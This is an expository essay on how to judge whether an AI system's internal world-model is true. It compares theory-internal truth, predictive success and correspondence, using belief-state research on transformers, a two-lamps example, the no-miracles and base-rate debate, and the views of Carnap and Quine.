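# Truth Within a Theory, Predictive Success, and the Judging of AI World-Models

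## The question and the ideas it needs

A world-model is the part of a trained AI system that represents whatever produces the system's data. An AI weather system outputs a prediction of tomorrow's rainfall, but it may also contain quantities that represent pressure or humidity in places with no instruments. People who judge the system can compare the predicted rainfall with the rain that falls. They usually cannot check the inner quantities this way, but they still want to know whether the world-model is true, if only because a forecast can be right for reasons that will not hold next year. People have long disputed what "true" should mean here. It might mean true by the definitions of some theory, whether the system's own or the judge's. It might mean only that the predictions succeed, or it might mean that the model fits a world that is independent of every theory.

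The idea of a world-model predates AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives (Quanta Magazine, *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). AI researchers have since applied the term to video generators, simulators and much else. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or changes. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects stricter definitions, some of which require a world-model to preserve causal structure. The broad sense is more useful here because whether a system has the causes right is part of what is in dispute.

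### From prediction to hidden states

A language model is first trained on a single task, using data that nobody has labeled with what produced it. The model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain why a network might represent the source anyway. One of their examples is an artificial source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has three hidden states: about to emit the fixed 0, about to emit the fixed 1, and about to emit the random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point assigns each state probability 1/3.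 If the first digit is 1, it was the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the random digit with probability 1/3. The source is therefore about to emit the random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second digit is also 1, the next must be 0, because two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by the random digit.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Let the row vector η hold the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, and let the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ hold, for each pair of states, the probability that the source emits x while moving from one to the other. After x, the new probabilities are

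η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the result add up to one. Researchers call η a belief state, without meaning that the network has beliefs in the everyday sense.

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next digit. The next digit is 0 with probability 1/2 after either 10 or 01. But after 01 the source always tosses its coin next, so the digit after next is certain to be 0, whereas after 10 that digit is 0 with probability only 1/4. A system that has to predict well at every step can therefore benefit from distinguishing the two cases internally, even though its immediate prediction is the same for both.

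Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained one on another three-state source and then fitted a linear probe, a simple linear function that reads a chosen quantity off a network's internal activity. From 64 internal numbers, the probe recovered the correct belief states in the fractal pattern that the theory predicts. The pattern vanished when the researchers shuffled which sequence went with which belief state. On a source where many distinct belief states share a next-token prediction, distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with five separate processes and a vocabulary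 of 432 tokens, each token standing for one combination of the five outputs. The network received only the tokens, yet its activity settled into about 10 dimensions, the number needed to track the five processes separately. Tracking all their joint states would have taken 242 dimensions.

A parallel argument starts from how agents act. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices.

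None of this guarantees a tidy world-model. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some sources, the final internal state of a standard next-token predictor need not be a belief state. Quanta Magazine's account favours the view that language models learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that do not form one consistent picture. Both sides of that dispute can agree that the predictions are good, so it is hard for a judge to settle it by predictive success.

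A system's predictions are easier to judge than its internal states. A common score adds −log₂ *p* bits for each token that arrives, where *p* is the probability the system gave that token. Anyone with the data can compute the total, because tokens are observables, quantities whose values the judge can check directly. The hidden state of the source is a latent variable, a quantity introduced in a model to explain the observables, and the judge can't check it directly. The researchers who trained networks on artificial sources could check the networks' internal states only because they had written the sources and so knew the true hidden states. Nobody knows these for ordinary text, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this lack of ground-truth labels as the obstacle to confirming that a structure inside a language model is a belief state. One response is to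 test models on problems where the truth is known and extrapolate. Vafa, a researcher quoted in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, hopes that success on such problems will justify more faith in a model's predictions where "we don't really know what the truth is".

Engineers disagree about whether to value a world-model as an instrument for understanding or for prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes both views and favors understanding, on the grounds that a model can generate plausible futures and still be wrong about the hidden state and the causes.

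### Three things "the model is right" can mean

Someone reaches a bus stop at eleven at night and wonders whether the last bus has gone. The timetable lists the last departure as 22:50, so "the last bus has gone" is true within the timetable, whatever has happened on the road. The person may also have evidence for or against the claim, and the bus has in fact either left or not.

Each of these can hold without the other two. Suppose the timetable implies that the last bus has gone, but six people are waiting and a tracking app correctly shows the bus two stops away. The claim that the last bus has gone then holds only within the timetable. On another night the timetable lists a 23:15 bus that is still due, but the stop is deserted and a taxi driver reports having seen the last bus leave. That is decent evidence for the claim, but it is misleading, because the driver mistook a coach for the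 bus, which is still on its way. On a third night the 23:15 is again still due according to the timetable and a crowd is waiting, but the bus came early, before anyone arrived. The last bus has gone, contrary to the timetable and all the evidence available to the people at the stop.

Each sense has a name. Theory-internal truth is truth as a given theory or model defines it, in terms of its own objects and vocabulary. An evidential standard is a test of how well a model's predictions match what people observe. Correspondence is the view that a claim is true when a world independent of the claim is the way the claim describes it. In the bus example, the walker can always phone the depot to check. Someone judging a world-model often has no similar way to check, so it matters a lot which of the three senses they mean.

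### Tarski's schema and truth in a structure

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski supplied the most widely used tool for talking about truth precisely. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, starts from an example: the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The general schema is

X is true if, and only if, p,

with any sentence in place of p and a name of that sentence in place of X. Quotation marks make the name, so the left side is about a sentence and the right side is about snow. The schema is a test for definitions and not itself a definition. A definition of "true" for some language is adequate if every instance of the schema for that language follows from it (and the definition has to sit, on pain of contradiction, in a richer language than the one it covers).

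Tarski stressed that the schema doesn't determine when anyone is entitled to assert that snow is white. It implies only that whoever asserts this must be ready to assert that the sentence "snow is white" is true. Realists, idealists and empiricists can all accept the schema without giving up their positions, and Tarski granted that no general test for truth follows from it. Correspondence theorists and defenders of theory-internal truth disagree about how to read its right-hand side. A correspondence theorist takes "snow is white" there to be about stuff that would be white whatever anyone's theory was, while a defender of theory-internal truth takes it to be one more sentence of the theory in which the schema is stated.

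Logicians also speak of truth in a structure, which Tarski and Robert Vaught put into its modern form in 1956. A structure consists of a domain, which is a set of objects, and an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects (or of ordered pairs) to each predicate. The same sentence can be true in one structure and false in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* gives the example "Beth is older than Matt". The sentence is true when the names refer to two members of a certain family, and false when "Beth" refers to the number 2, "Matt" refers to 3 and "older than" means "greater than".

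Here is a structure with three objects, two lamps and a switch:

- Domain: {lamp 1, lamp 2, switch}
- "Lamp" applies to: {lamp 1, lamp 2}
- "Switch" applies to: {switch}
- "Controls" applies to the pairs: {(switch, lamp 1), (switch, lamp 2)}

The sentence "something controls every lamp" is true in the structure if some object in the domain comes first in a "controls" pair with each lamp. Neither lamp does, but the switch comes first in a pair with lamp 1 and in another with lamp 2, the only lamps, so the sentence is true. If we remove the switch from the domain and let "controls" apply only to the pair (lamp 1, lamp 2), the sentence is false, because lamp 1 controls lamp 2 but not itself, and lamp 2 controls nothing.

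Every step of such a check relies on truth in the ordinary sense, for instance on whether it is true that a certain pair is in a certain set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* explains that "true in this structure" is a paraphrase of "true, when interpreted in this way", so truth in a structure depends on ordinary truth. The entry also distinguishes two senses of "model". Logicians call a structure a "model" of the sentences that are true in it, whereas in AI and most of science a model is the thing that describes.

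### Two lamps and three models

Two lamps stand in a room. Every minute they are either both on or both off, and an observer who may only watch writes down the readings. Three models of what lies behind them are:

| Model | What happens each minute | Both on | Both off | One on, one off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | A hidden fair switch lands up or down. Up turns both lamps on, down turns both off. | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
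| Copy | Lamp 1 is on half the time. Lamp 2 copies lamp 1. | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reversed-switch | A hidden fair switch lands up or down. Down turns both lamps on, up turns both off. | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In Switch, both lamps are on exactly when the switch is up, which has probability 1/2. In Copy, lamp 1 is on with probability 1/2, and lamp 2 is then on with probability 1, so both are on with probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. In Reversed-switch, both lamps are on exactly when the switch is down, which also has probability 1/2. The same reasoning gives probability 1/2 for both lamps being off in each case.

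Watching for longer does not distinguish the models. If each minute is independent of the others, all three models assign probability (1/2)ⁿ to any record of *n* minutes in which the lamps always agree, and probability 0 to any record in which they ever disagree. By the score above, each model loses exactly one bit a minute, however long the record. Models that assign the same probabilities to every possible observation are empirically equivalent. Philosophers use the term underdetermination when the evidence fits several models that disagree about what exists or what causes what. The equivalence here depends on the observer not intervening. If someone forced lamp 1 on, lamp 2 would follow if Copy were right but not if Switch were.

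"There is a switch" is true in Switch. Copy has no equivalent sentence, because its only objects are two lamps and its vocabulary has no word for anything else. A judge could add the word "switch" and let it apply to nothing, which would make the sentence false, but the sentence would then belong to the judge's language rather than Copy's.

"The switch is up whenever the lamps are on" is true in Switch and false in Reversed-switch. If "up" means pointing at the ceiling, the two models contradict each other, but if it is only a label for one of two hidden positions, they may be the same model in two notations. Deciding between these readings takes an account of reference, the relation between a word or internal state and the thing it stands for. A researcher might also probe a trained network that predicts the lamps and find an internal quantity that takes one value when they are on and another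 when they are off. That quantity would match both the position of the switch and the state of lamp 1 perfectly, so deciding which of them it stands for takes an account of reference too.

### Three positions

Defenders of correspondence hold that a world-model is right when it represents the world the way it is independently of any model, whether or not anyone can check. Defenders of theory-internal truth hold that "true" has a definite meaning only within a theory, so anyone who calls a world-model true speaks from inside that model or from inside a theory of their own. Defenders of the predictive standard require only that a world-model's predictions match what people observe. They regard any further question about its truth as pointless or as a roundabout question about predictions.

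These positions are related to the older correspondence, coherence and pragmatist theories of truth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* surveys. Intuitions tend to split on one of the entry's examples, the claim that there is uranium in a region of the universe too distant for anyone to inspect before the universe ends. A realist holds that the uranium is there or it isn't. Someone who equates truth with what people could in principle verify has no reason to call the claim either true or false. A permanently sealed box behind the two lamps raises the same question on a smaller scale, namely whether Switch and Copy still differ about anything.

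Other disagreements concern what a judge can do. *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* distinguishes how useful a model is from how well it matches reality, and describes usefulness as fairly easy to evaluate. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* raises the harder objection that correspondence theorists must assume a world to check against before they have any criterion of truth. A defender of correspondence can answer that a definition of truth need not provide a test for it, and that Tarski's doesn't, but someone judging a network still needs a test. How much a judge lacks without one depends partly on empirical questions: whether networks that predict equally well tend to end up with the same latent variables, how much acting on a system narrows down the models that observation leaves open, and whether a judge can get an AI to report what its own model contains.

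## Truth as fit with an independent world

In 1912 Bertrand Russell wrote that a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. The idea goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes many versions, which differ over what correspondence is and which part of reality it involves. One of the older versions suits world-models because it explains truth in terms of objects. It counts "the switch is up" as true if "the switch" refers to an object and that object is up. A model can go wrong in two ways. If the room with the two lamps contains no switch, the Switch model refers to nothing. If there is a switch but it points down whenever the lamps are on, the model refers to the right object but misdescribes it.

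"True" is a slightly awkward word for a network, because a network contains numbers rather than sentences. It is easier to think of the network as a map. A street map can be more or less accurate, depending on how well it matches the streets.

### Why predictions and results need different names

*The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts with an experiment in child psychology. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. Children under four say the box, because that is where the marble is. Older children keep track of where Sally believes the marble is as well as where it actually is, so they say the basket. Sally's belief is a pattern of activity in her brain and the marble is a small plastic ball, so calling her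 belief false means comparing two different kinds of thing.

A sceptic can object that nobody ever compares a belief with reality. The child only compares its own belief about Sally with its own belief about the marble, so perhaps people who talk about truth are just privileging their own opinions. Yudkowsky replies that a person's beliefs determine what the person predicts, but only reality determines what happens. Someone who firmly believes they can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but they will still fall. Because predictions and results sometimes differ, their sources need different names, and Yudkowsky calls the source of predictions "belief" and the source of results "reality". The two also interact, as when light from an untied shoelace enters the eye, a signal reaches the brain, and the person stops believing that the laces are tied.

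This is a reason to have two words, but not yet a reason for one of them to be "true". Tarski's schema lets a speaker replace "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true" with "Jane believes the sky is blue, and the sky is blue". Yudkowsky imagines an AI that always talks in the second way and has nobody to argue with. It has stored a 98% probability that it is daytime and the sky is clear, so it predicts that its camera will detect blue. Someone then ships the computer to another continent, where the camera detects the near-black of night. The AI can work out, without any notion of truth, that it had stored "day", that it was really night, and that rewriting its memory would not have changed the sky.

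An AI does need a concept of truth to state general lessons about beliefs. For example, an accurate map of any city makes its user more likely to reach the airport on time, and nobody can draw one without looking at the buildings. True beliefs are also more likely than false ones to produce correct predictions, so an agent that puts more trust in hypotheses that predict well should end up with a truer model of the world. Even an isolated AI would need generalisations like these to improve how it forms beliefs.

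Philosophers called deflationists hold that "true" is just a convenient device for making such generalisations, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that they make much the same point about its usefulness. The need for a general concept of truth therefore doesn't favour correspondence by itself. The claim that true beliefs are more likely to predict successfully supports correspondence better. If "true" meant "predicts successfully", that claim would be close to empty, but Yudkowsky intends it as a substantive claim, which could turn out to be wrong, about how prediction relates to something else.

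### The photon beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky offers an example to defenders of the predictive standard who distinguish predictions from results but see no use for a reality behind the results. Suppose someone fires a photon into the void between galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the photon eventually crosses the cosmological horizon and can never return to Earth, even if a mirror reflects it straight back. No experiment on Earth could then distinguish "the photon still exists" from "the photon blinked out of existence when it crossed". Yudkowsky still holds that the first claim is true and the second false, because a photon that vanished would violate the conservation of energy and behave unlike every photon anyone has observed. The answer can also affect decisions, since nobody would send a colony ship past the horizon if they thought it would cease to exist there.

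This is a good argument against verificationism, the doctrine that a claim means nothing unless its truth would make some difference to what people observe. I think most readers will share the intuition about the photon, and a verificationist has to explain why it is mistaken. The ship differs slightly because its passengers would notice that they still existed. It shows that a claim one party can't check by observation can still matter a great deal to someone else.

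The example is a weaker objection to theory-internal truth. Current physics implies that the photon continues, so "the photon still exists" is true within current physics, and a defender of theory-internal truth can agree with Yudkowsky about it. The two sides disagree about whether physics could be wrong here. A correspondence theorist has to say that it could, and that people on Earth might never discover the error. Critics count this against the view, but its defenders think it is what independence means.

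### Prediction as evidence of truth

Correspondence theorists treat predictive success as evidence that a model is true, but deny that it is what makes the model true, because a model can predict observations correctly while getting the mechanism wrong. Ptolemy's astronomy placed the planets on epicycles, small circles whose centres travel along larger circles around the Earth. By adding epicycles, astronomers could match the observed positions as closely as they liked, but no planet moves on an epicycle. Similarly, a person who had lived their whole life inside a simulation could learn that dropping a brick on one's foot hurts, and build a reliable science of such regularities, without learning anything about the computer that produces them.

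The example of the two lamps supports the same point. If truth were just predictive success, Switch and Copy would both be true of the same room, and the room would both contain a hidden switch and not contain one. Someone could still equate truth with predictive success by saying that each is true only in its own terms, but they would then be adopting theory-internal truth.

Treating prediction as evidence has a precise meaning in probability theory. A successful prediction multiplies the odds that a model is true by the ratio

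P(success | true) / P(success | false).

If false models rarely predict well, the ratio is large and predictive success is strong evidence of truth. If they predict as well as true ones, as with Switch and Copy, the ratio is 1 and success is no evidence. A correspondence theorist who wants to use predictive success as evidence of truth therefore has to argue that false models rarely predict well.

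### The no-miracles argument

The standard argument for this comes from the debate over scientific realism, which Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory*, describes as roughly the view that well-confirmed scientific theories are typically approximately true. Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd gave the argument its best-known forms in the 1970s and 1980s. It runs as follows:

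1. Some theories make extremely accurate predictions, including predictions of things that nobody had observed before.
2. If these theories were very far from the truth, their accuracy would be a miracle.
3. An explanation that does without miracles is better than one that needs them.
4. So these theories are probably approximately true, and the unobservable things they posit probably exist.

The successes are real. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender 2004) mentions quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the magnetic moment of the electron to better than one part in a billion. It matters that the predictions in step 1 are novel, because anyone can adjust a theory until it fits data they already have. Step 4 contains two conclusions, one about whether theories are true and one about whether words such as "electron" refer to anything. Putnam himself later argued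 that even a perfectly successful theory leaves reference indeterminate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the argument to neural networks. They point out that a trained network, much like a theory, is a compact product of past data that yields predictions about new data. Networks classify images, play Go and write code successfully on inputs that were not in their training data. This success would be miraculous if their internal representations and computations did not at least roughly match entities and laws in the data, and so in the world the data came from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore draw both traditional conclusions, that networks that generalise well probably contain approximately correct theories of their subject and that the internal states of these networks probably stand for real things.

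Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they count a network's activity as a representation only if it meets three conditions. The activity must carry information about some property, so that a probe can read the property off. The network must use this information, so that its performance falls if a researcher removes it. And the activity must be able to misrepresent, so that copying in activity from a different input can make the network treat the current input as having a property it lacks.

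Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument again, to the researchers who study networks. Suppose a researcher's explanation of a network correctly predicts the activity at every layer, and the activity meets the three conditions. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not roughly describe what the network computes. This second use seems to me more secure than the first, because the researcher can inspect and alter every number in the network, while nobody can do that with whatever produced the training data.

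The first use leaves a gap between the data and the world. A network that generalises to new text has picked up a regularity that holds beyond its training examples, but the regularity could be in how people write and not in what they write about. The two lamps raise a further difficulty, because a network that works like Copy will keep predicting well even if there really is a switch. Its success is not a miracle, since Copy is right that the lamps always agree. The no-miracles argument supports the conclusion that a successful model has something right, but it takes more to show that this includes the latent variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves grant that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

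The philosophy journal *Synthese* has since published a more cautious version. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) is by a team that had earlier argued for representations, but now argues only for "quasi-representations", internal states that would be representations if they were about anything. The paper's main example is GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting. The team counts it as an advantage that anti-realists can accept the new conclusion. That conclusion only partly helps a correspondence theorist, because a state that is not about anything cannot be right or wrong about the weather.

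### The base-rate objection

In *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, Howson (2013) argues that the whole family of arguments commits the base-rate fallacy. Magnus and Callender explain the fallacy with a medical test. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will have the disease. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 2% chance of being ill, even though the test seems excellent.

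Suppose that 1% of the candidate models of some system are true, that true models always predict well, and that false ones predict well 5% of the time. Of 10,000 candidates, all 100 true models predict well, and so do 495 of the 9,900 false ones. A judge who picks a model because it predicts well therefore has a 100/595, or about 17%, chance of picking a true one. Predicting well raises the probability that a model is true from 1% to 17%, but the model is still probably false.

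The answer depends heavily on the share of true models at the start. The table varies this share and keeps the other two assumptions fixed.

| Share of candidates that are true | Share of candidates that predict well | Probability that a model that predicts well is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 6% | 17% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 25% | 29% | 87% |
| 50% | 53% | 95% |

The premises of the no-miracles argument concern only how often true and false theories succeed, so they do not determine which row applies. Magnus and Callender show how easily an assumption about this can go unnoticed. In one of their reconstructions, a theory has a 90% chance of succeeding overall, a 95% chance if it is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. These numbers are consistent only if the theory already had a 94% probability of being true before anyone considered its success. The apparent support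 for realism, a 99.7% probability that a successful theory is true, depends on that assumption.

They conclude that the realist faces a dilemma. If there is some independent way to know how many candidate theories are true, the no-miracles argument is superfluous. If there isn't, the realist has to assume that a fair number are true, which is what the anti-realist disputes. Medicine can escape this dilemma because patients with the disease eventually develop symptoms, but philosophers have no comparable later sign that a theory is true.

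### The realist's reply

Some realists reject the comparison with a medical test. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the comparison wrongly treats theories as random draws from a population. Devitt (2019), in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy*, adds that realists meant to defend only a restricted group of well-established theories. Both points seem fair as descriptions of what realists have in mind. But neither provides a number for the first column of the table, and a sceptic who thinks true theories are rare even in a select group can remain unconvinced.

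Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, have a reply that does supply one. The objection, they argue, applies when a realist starts from a single successful theory, but not when the realist starts from how often theories in a whole field succeed. This amounts to reading the table from its middle column, which people can observe. Write T for "the theory is approximately true", S for "it is successful", and k for the highest probability of success that a false theory can have. Every success comes from either a true theory or a false one, so

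P(S) = P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) P(not T) ≤ P(T) + k,

and therefore P(T) ≥ P(S) − k. If 29% of the theories that scientists have tested in a field turn out to be successful, and false theories succeed at most 5% of the time, then at least 24% of the theories are true. The share of true theories is no longer a free assumption. In the earlier example, to say that 1% of the models are true is also to say that only about 6% of them predict well, and a judge may be able to check that.

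It is unclear whether anyone can count a field's theories, and Magnus and Callender think it impossible even to sample them fairly. In *An argument against global no miracles arguments* (2018), the philosopher Florian Boge also doubts that a track record carries over to a new theory. Even if several weather forecasters in ancient Greece had been somewhat successful, Boge argues, nobody would expect the same of an unknown newcomer merely because the newcomer also talked about the weather. Nyström answers that such doubts don't make the argument fallacious, and that in principle more data can settle how likely a new theory is to succeed.

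The reply depends, however, on k, the rate at which false models predict well. Suppose 53% of the models in some field predict well. If false models do so 5% of the time, half of all models are true, and a successful one has a 95% chance of being true. If false models predict well 50% of the time, only about 5% of all models are true, and a successful one has about a 10% chance of being true. A judge can't determine which of these is right by observing how often models succeed.

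For neural networks, k could easily be high. Training adjusts a network until it predicts well, and developers discard most of those that don't, so nearly every network that reaches a judge is successful, whether or not its world-model is true. Magnus and Callender make a similar point about published theories: scientists chose them partly for their success, so their success is little evidence of how success relates to truth. But with networks, unlike theories, a researcher could measure k directly, at least for one kind of source, by writing an artificial source, training thousands of networks on it, and counting how many predict well with the wrong hidden states. Applying the figure to a network trained on ordinary text raises Boge's problem again, since the text may resemble the artificial source no more than the newcomer resembles the older forecasters.

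Some realists prefer to present the no-miracles argument as an inference to the best explanation, without probabilities. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks a purely probabilistic version is unlikely to succeed and considers this alternative, but warns that it gives realists a weaker answer to an objection from history.

### Successful theories that were false

The philosopher Larry Laudan made that objection famous in 1981. He listed theories that succeeded in their day but whose central objects, scientists now believe, never existed. Chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. Physicists explained heat as the flow of a weightless fluid called caloric, and light as waves in an ether that filled all of space. Laudan claimed that for every highly successful past theory that still seems to refer to real things, one could find half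 a dozen that do not. Taken at face value, this means that six out of seven successful past theories were false. If present theories are like past ones, a successful theory today has about a one in seven chance of being true. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

Magnus and Callender point out that Laudan's argument commits the base-rate fallacy too. Six out of seven successful past theories could have been false either because success is a poor guide to truth or because hardly any past theories were true. Suppose again that true theories always succeed. Laudan's figure then follows if one past theory in seven was true and false theories always succeeded as well, so that success was no evidence of truth. It also follows if fewer than 1% of past theories were true and false ones succeeded only 5% of the time, in which case success was strong evidence of truth. A realist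 can accept the second explanation and add that present theories come from a pool with a larger share of true ones. The historical cases still matter, because each is a false theory that predicted well, and enough of them would make it hard to believe that false theories rarely succeed.

Most realists have responded by narrowing their claim to selective realism, which holds that a theory's success is evidence only for the parts responsible for it. Caloric theory correctly predicts that a kilogram of water at 20 °C mixed with a kilogram at 60 °C will settle at about 40 °C. The calculation requires the cold water to gain as much heat as the hot water loses, but it doesn't require heat to be a fluid or any other substance. Physicists later abandoned the fluid and kept the calculation. Even the part they kept is true only within limits, since rubbing two objects together produces heat that neither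 contained before.

This reply is sensible, and it fits Copy, which is right that the lamps agree but possibly wrong about why. However, the parts responsible for a theory's success are much easier to identify in hindsight. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that light waves obviously needed an ether to travel through, and would have listed it among the indispensable parts of their theory. Structural realists claim even less, only that successful theories get the relations between things right, whatever the things are.

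Identifying the responsible parts of a network is even harder. A historian can delete the sentence "heat is a fluid" from caloric theory and check whether the prediction still follows, but a network has no sentences to delete. According to Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated features, individual weights may mean nothing on their own, and the layers combine their inputs so nonlinearly that tracing how the network gets from features of the world to a prediction is practically impossible.

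To apply Ayonrinde and Jaburi's second condition, researchers remove part of a network's activity and see whether its predictions get worse. This identifies the parts that the network relies on, but a network can rely on a part that matches nothing in the world. Suppose a network works like Copy, predicting lamp 1 and then copying the result to lamp 2. If a researcher disables the copying step, the predictions for lamp 2 fall to chance, so the step is responsible for the network's success. But if a hidden switch controls both lamps, nothing passes from one lamp to the other, and the copying step corresponds to nothing in the room. Ptolemy's predictions similarly depended on epicycles, which also corresponded to nothing in the world.

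Freeborn (2026) takes an intermediate view in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, arguing that deep learning systems often contain internal models that track real regularities but are "symbolically misaligned" with the systems they describe. If this is right, a network could owe its success to something true even if none of its parts corresponded to a part of the world, and a judge who examined it part by part would miss what it had right. Kieval proposes that scientists build background knowledge of the subject into a network's architecture before training. This gives them some reason, though not conclusive, to think that what the network learns tracks the structure of the subject and doesn't merely predict it.

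Magnus and Callender would prefer philosophers to argue about particular things, such as atoms, rather than about successful theories in general. Physicists came to accept atoms because of specific evidence, including Jean Perrin's 1908 experiments on the jittering of small particles suspended in liquid. They didn't first have to show that successful theories are usually true. Someone judging an AI weather system could likewise take one internal quantity that seems to stand for air pressure over a stretch of ocean with no instruments, and send a ship there with a barometer to compare.

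## Truth as a notion within a theory

The ship's barometer can confirm the AI's figure for air pressure only to people who already accept some physics. The crew treat the height of a column of mercury as a measure of air pressure because they believe the weight of the air holds the column up. If the reading disagreed with the AI's figure, they might suspect the barometer, but they would need more physics to find the fault. Defenders of theory-internal truth think every check depends on theory in this way, because nobody can set aside all theories and compare one of them with the world directly.

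### Questions inside and outside a framework

Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) gave an early version of the idea. Carnap argued that talking about a new kind of thing requires a linguistic framework, which consists of new expressions and rules for using and testing sentences that contain them. Internal questions arise within a framework, such as "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?", which can be answered by looking, and "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?", which can be answered by calculating. External questions concern the framework as a whole, such as whether the world of physical things is real or whether numbers are real.

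Carnap thought that external questions, taken as questions of fact, have no answer. Something is real in the scientific sense if it has a place in the system of things, so it makes no sense to ask whether the system itself is real. People can still ask the practical question of whether to use the framework, and Carnap thought they should decide it by how efficient, fruitful and simple the framework is. This conflicts with the no-miracles argument. Carnap agreed that everyday talk about physical things works extremely well, but he thought this only makes it advisable to keep talking that way and does not confirm that the world of things is real.

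Facts can still influence the choice. Physicists use three spatial coordinates, a number that common observation strongly suggests but does not require. Carnap wrote that it might become advisable to use four if someone confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that a ball had moved out of a sealed box at a séance.

The dispute between Switch and Copy is internal in Carnap's sense. He classed the claim that there are electrons as internal, so anyone who makes it needs evidence for it, and a switch is a more ordinary object than an electron. An external question would arise if a network tracked a kind of quantity that no human science had a word for. Meteorologists could then ask whether introducing a word for it would improve their work, and Carnap would advise them not to ask the further question of whether such quantities are real.

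What counts as a framework is less clear. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's view that a framework is a natural language, so an internal question is just a question asked in, say, English. If that is right, a network's activity belongs to no framework until somebody describes it in a language.

### Quine: no truth higher than the theory's

The American philosopher W. V. Quine did not accept the division. According to Carnap, Quine saw no sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting a claim made in it. On this view, adopting the word "electron" and coming to believe in electrons are part of the same process, and evidence bears on all of it.

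Quine agreed that people speak of truth from within a theory. "Truth is immanent, and there is no higher", he wrote, in a passage that Kemp (2024) examines in *Quine's Tarskian Angle on Truth*. For Quine, to call a sentence true is to reaffirm it as part of one's current theory of nature. *Pursuit of Truth* (Quine, 1992) bases this on Tarski's schema. Calling the sentence "snow is white" true ascribes whiteness to snow, so the word "true" cancels the quotation marks. Quine thought nothing else in the correspondence theory was worth keeping, because "it is a fact that snow is white" adds nothing to "snow is white".

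Quine denied that truth changes whenever the theory does, as someone might conclude from the idea that calling a claim true only reaffirms it. His example was the claim that light rays are straight, which scientists once accepted and called true. When further research overturned it, they said that, to their surprise, light rays had never been straight, not that they had stopped being straight. Kemp stresses that, for Quine, a person who calls a sentence true is still talking about the world, in this case about light, which doesn't change when scientists change their minds. A relativist might say that the claim was true for one generation and false for the next. Quine can agree if this means only that the first generation believed it and the second did not. If it means more, the relativist is speaking from a position outside both generations' theories, and Quine thought there was no such position.

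Quine also thought that a claim can be true even if people can never find evidence for it. As Kemp points out, current physics implies that people will never know about many distant events. Quine can also allow that physics may be wrong about such events, including the fate of the photon beyond the cosmological horizon, since physicists have been wrong before. He rejected only the more general question of whether science as a whole matches things as they are in themselves.

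The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström objected that this makes it hard to see why anyone would want truth. He proposed that Quine should recognise a second, empirical kind of truth. Roughly, a theoretical sentence would be true in this sense if it belonged to a theory that implied every correct observable regularity, implied no incorrect ones, and contained no idle parts. Quine answered that people pursue particular truths for particular reasons, such as well-being or curiosity. Kemp defends Quine by comparing "true" with "fruit". A fruit-picking manual has to use the word "fruit", but its advice on picking isn't part of what the word means. Likewise, the aims of science aren't part of what "true" means.

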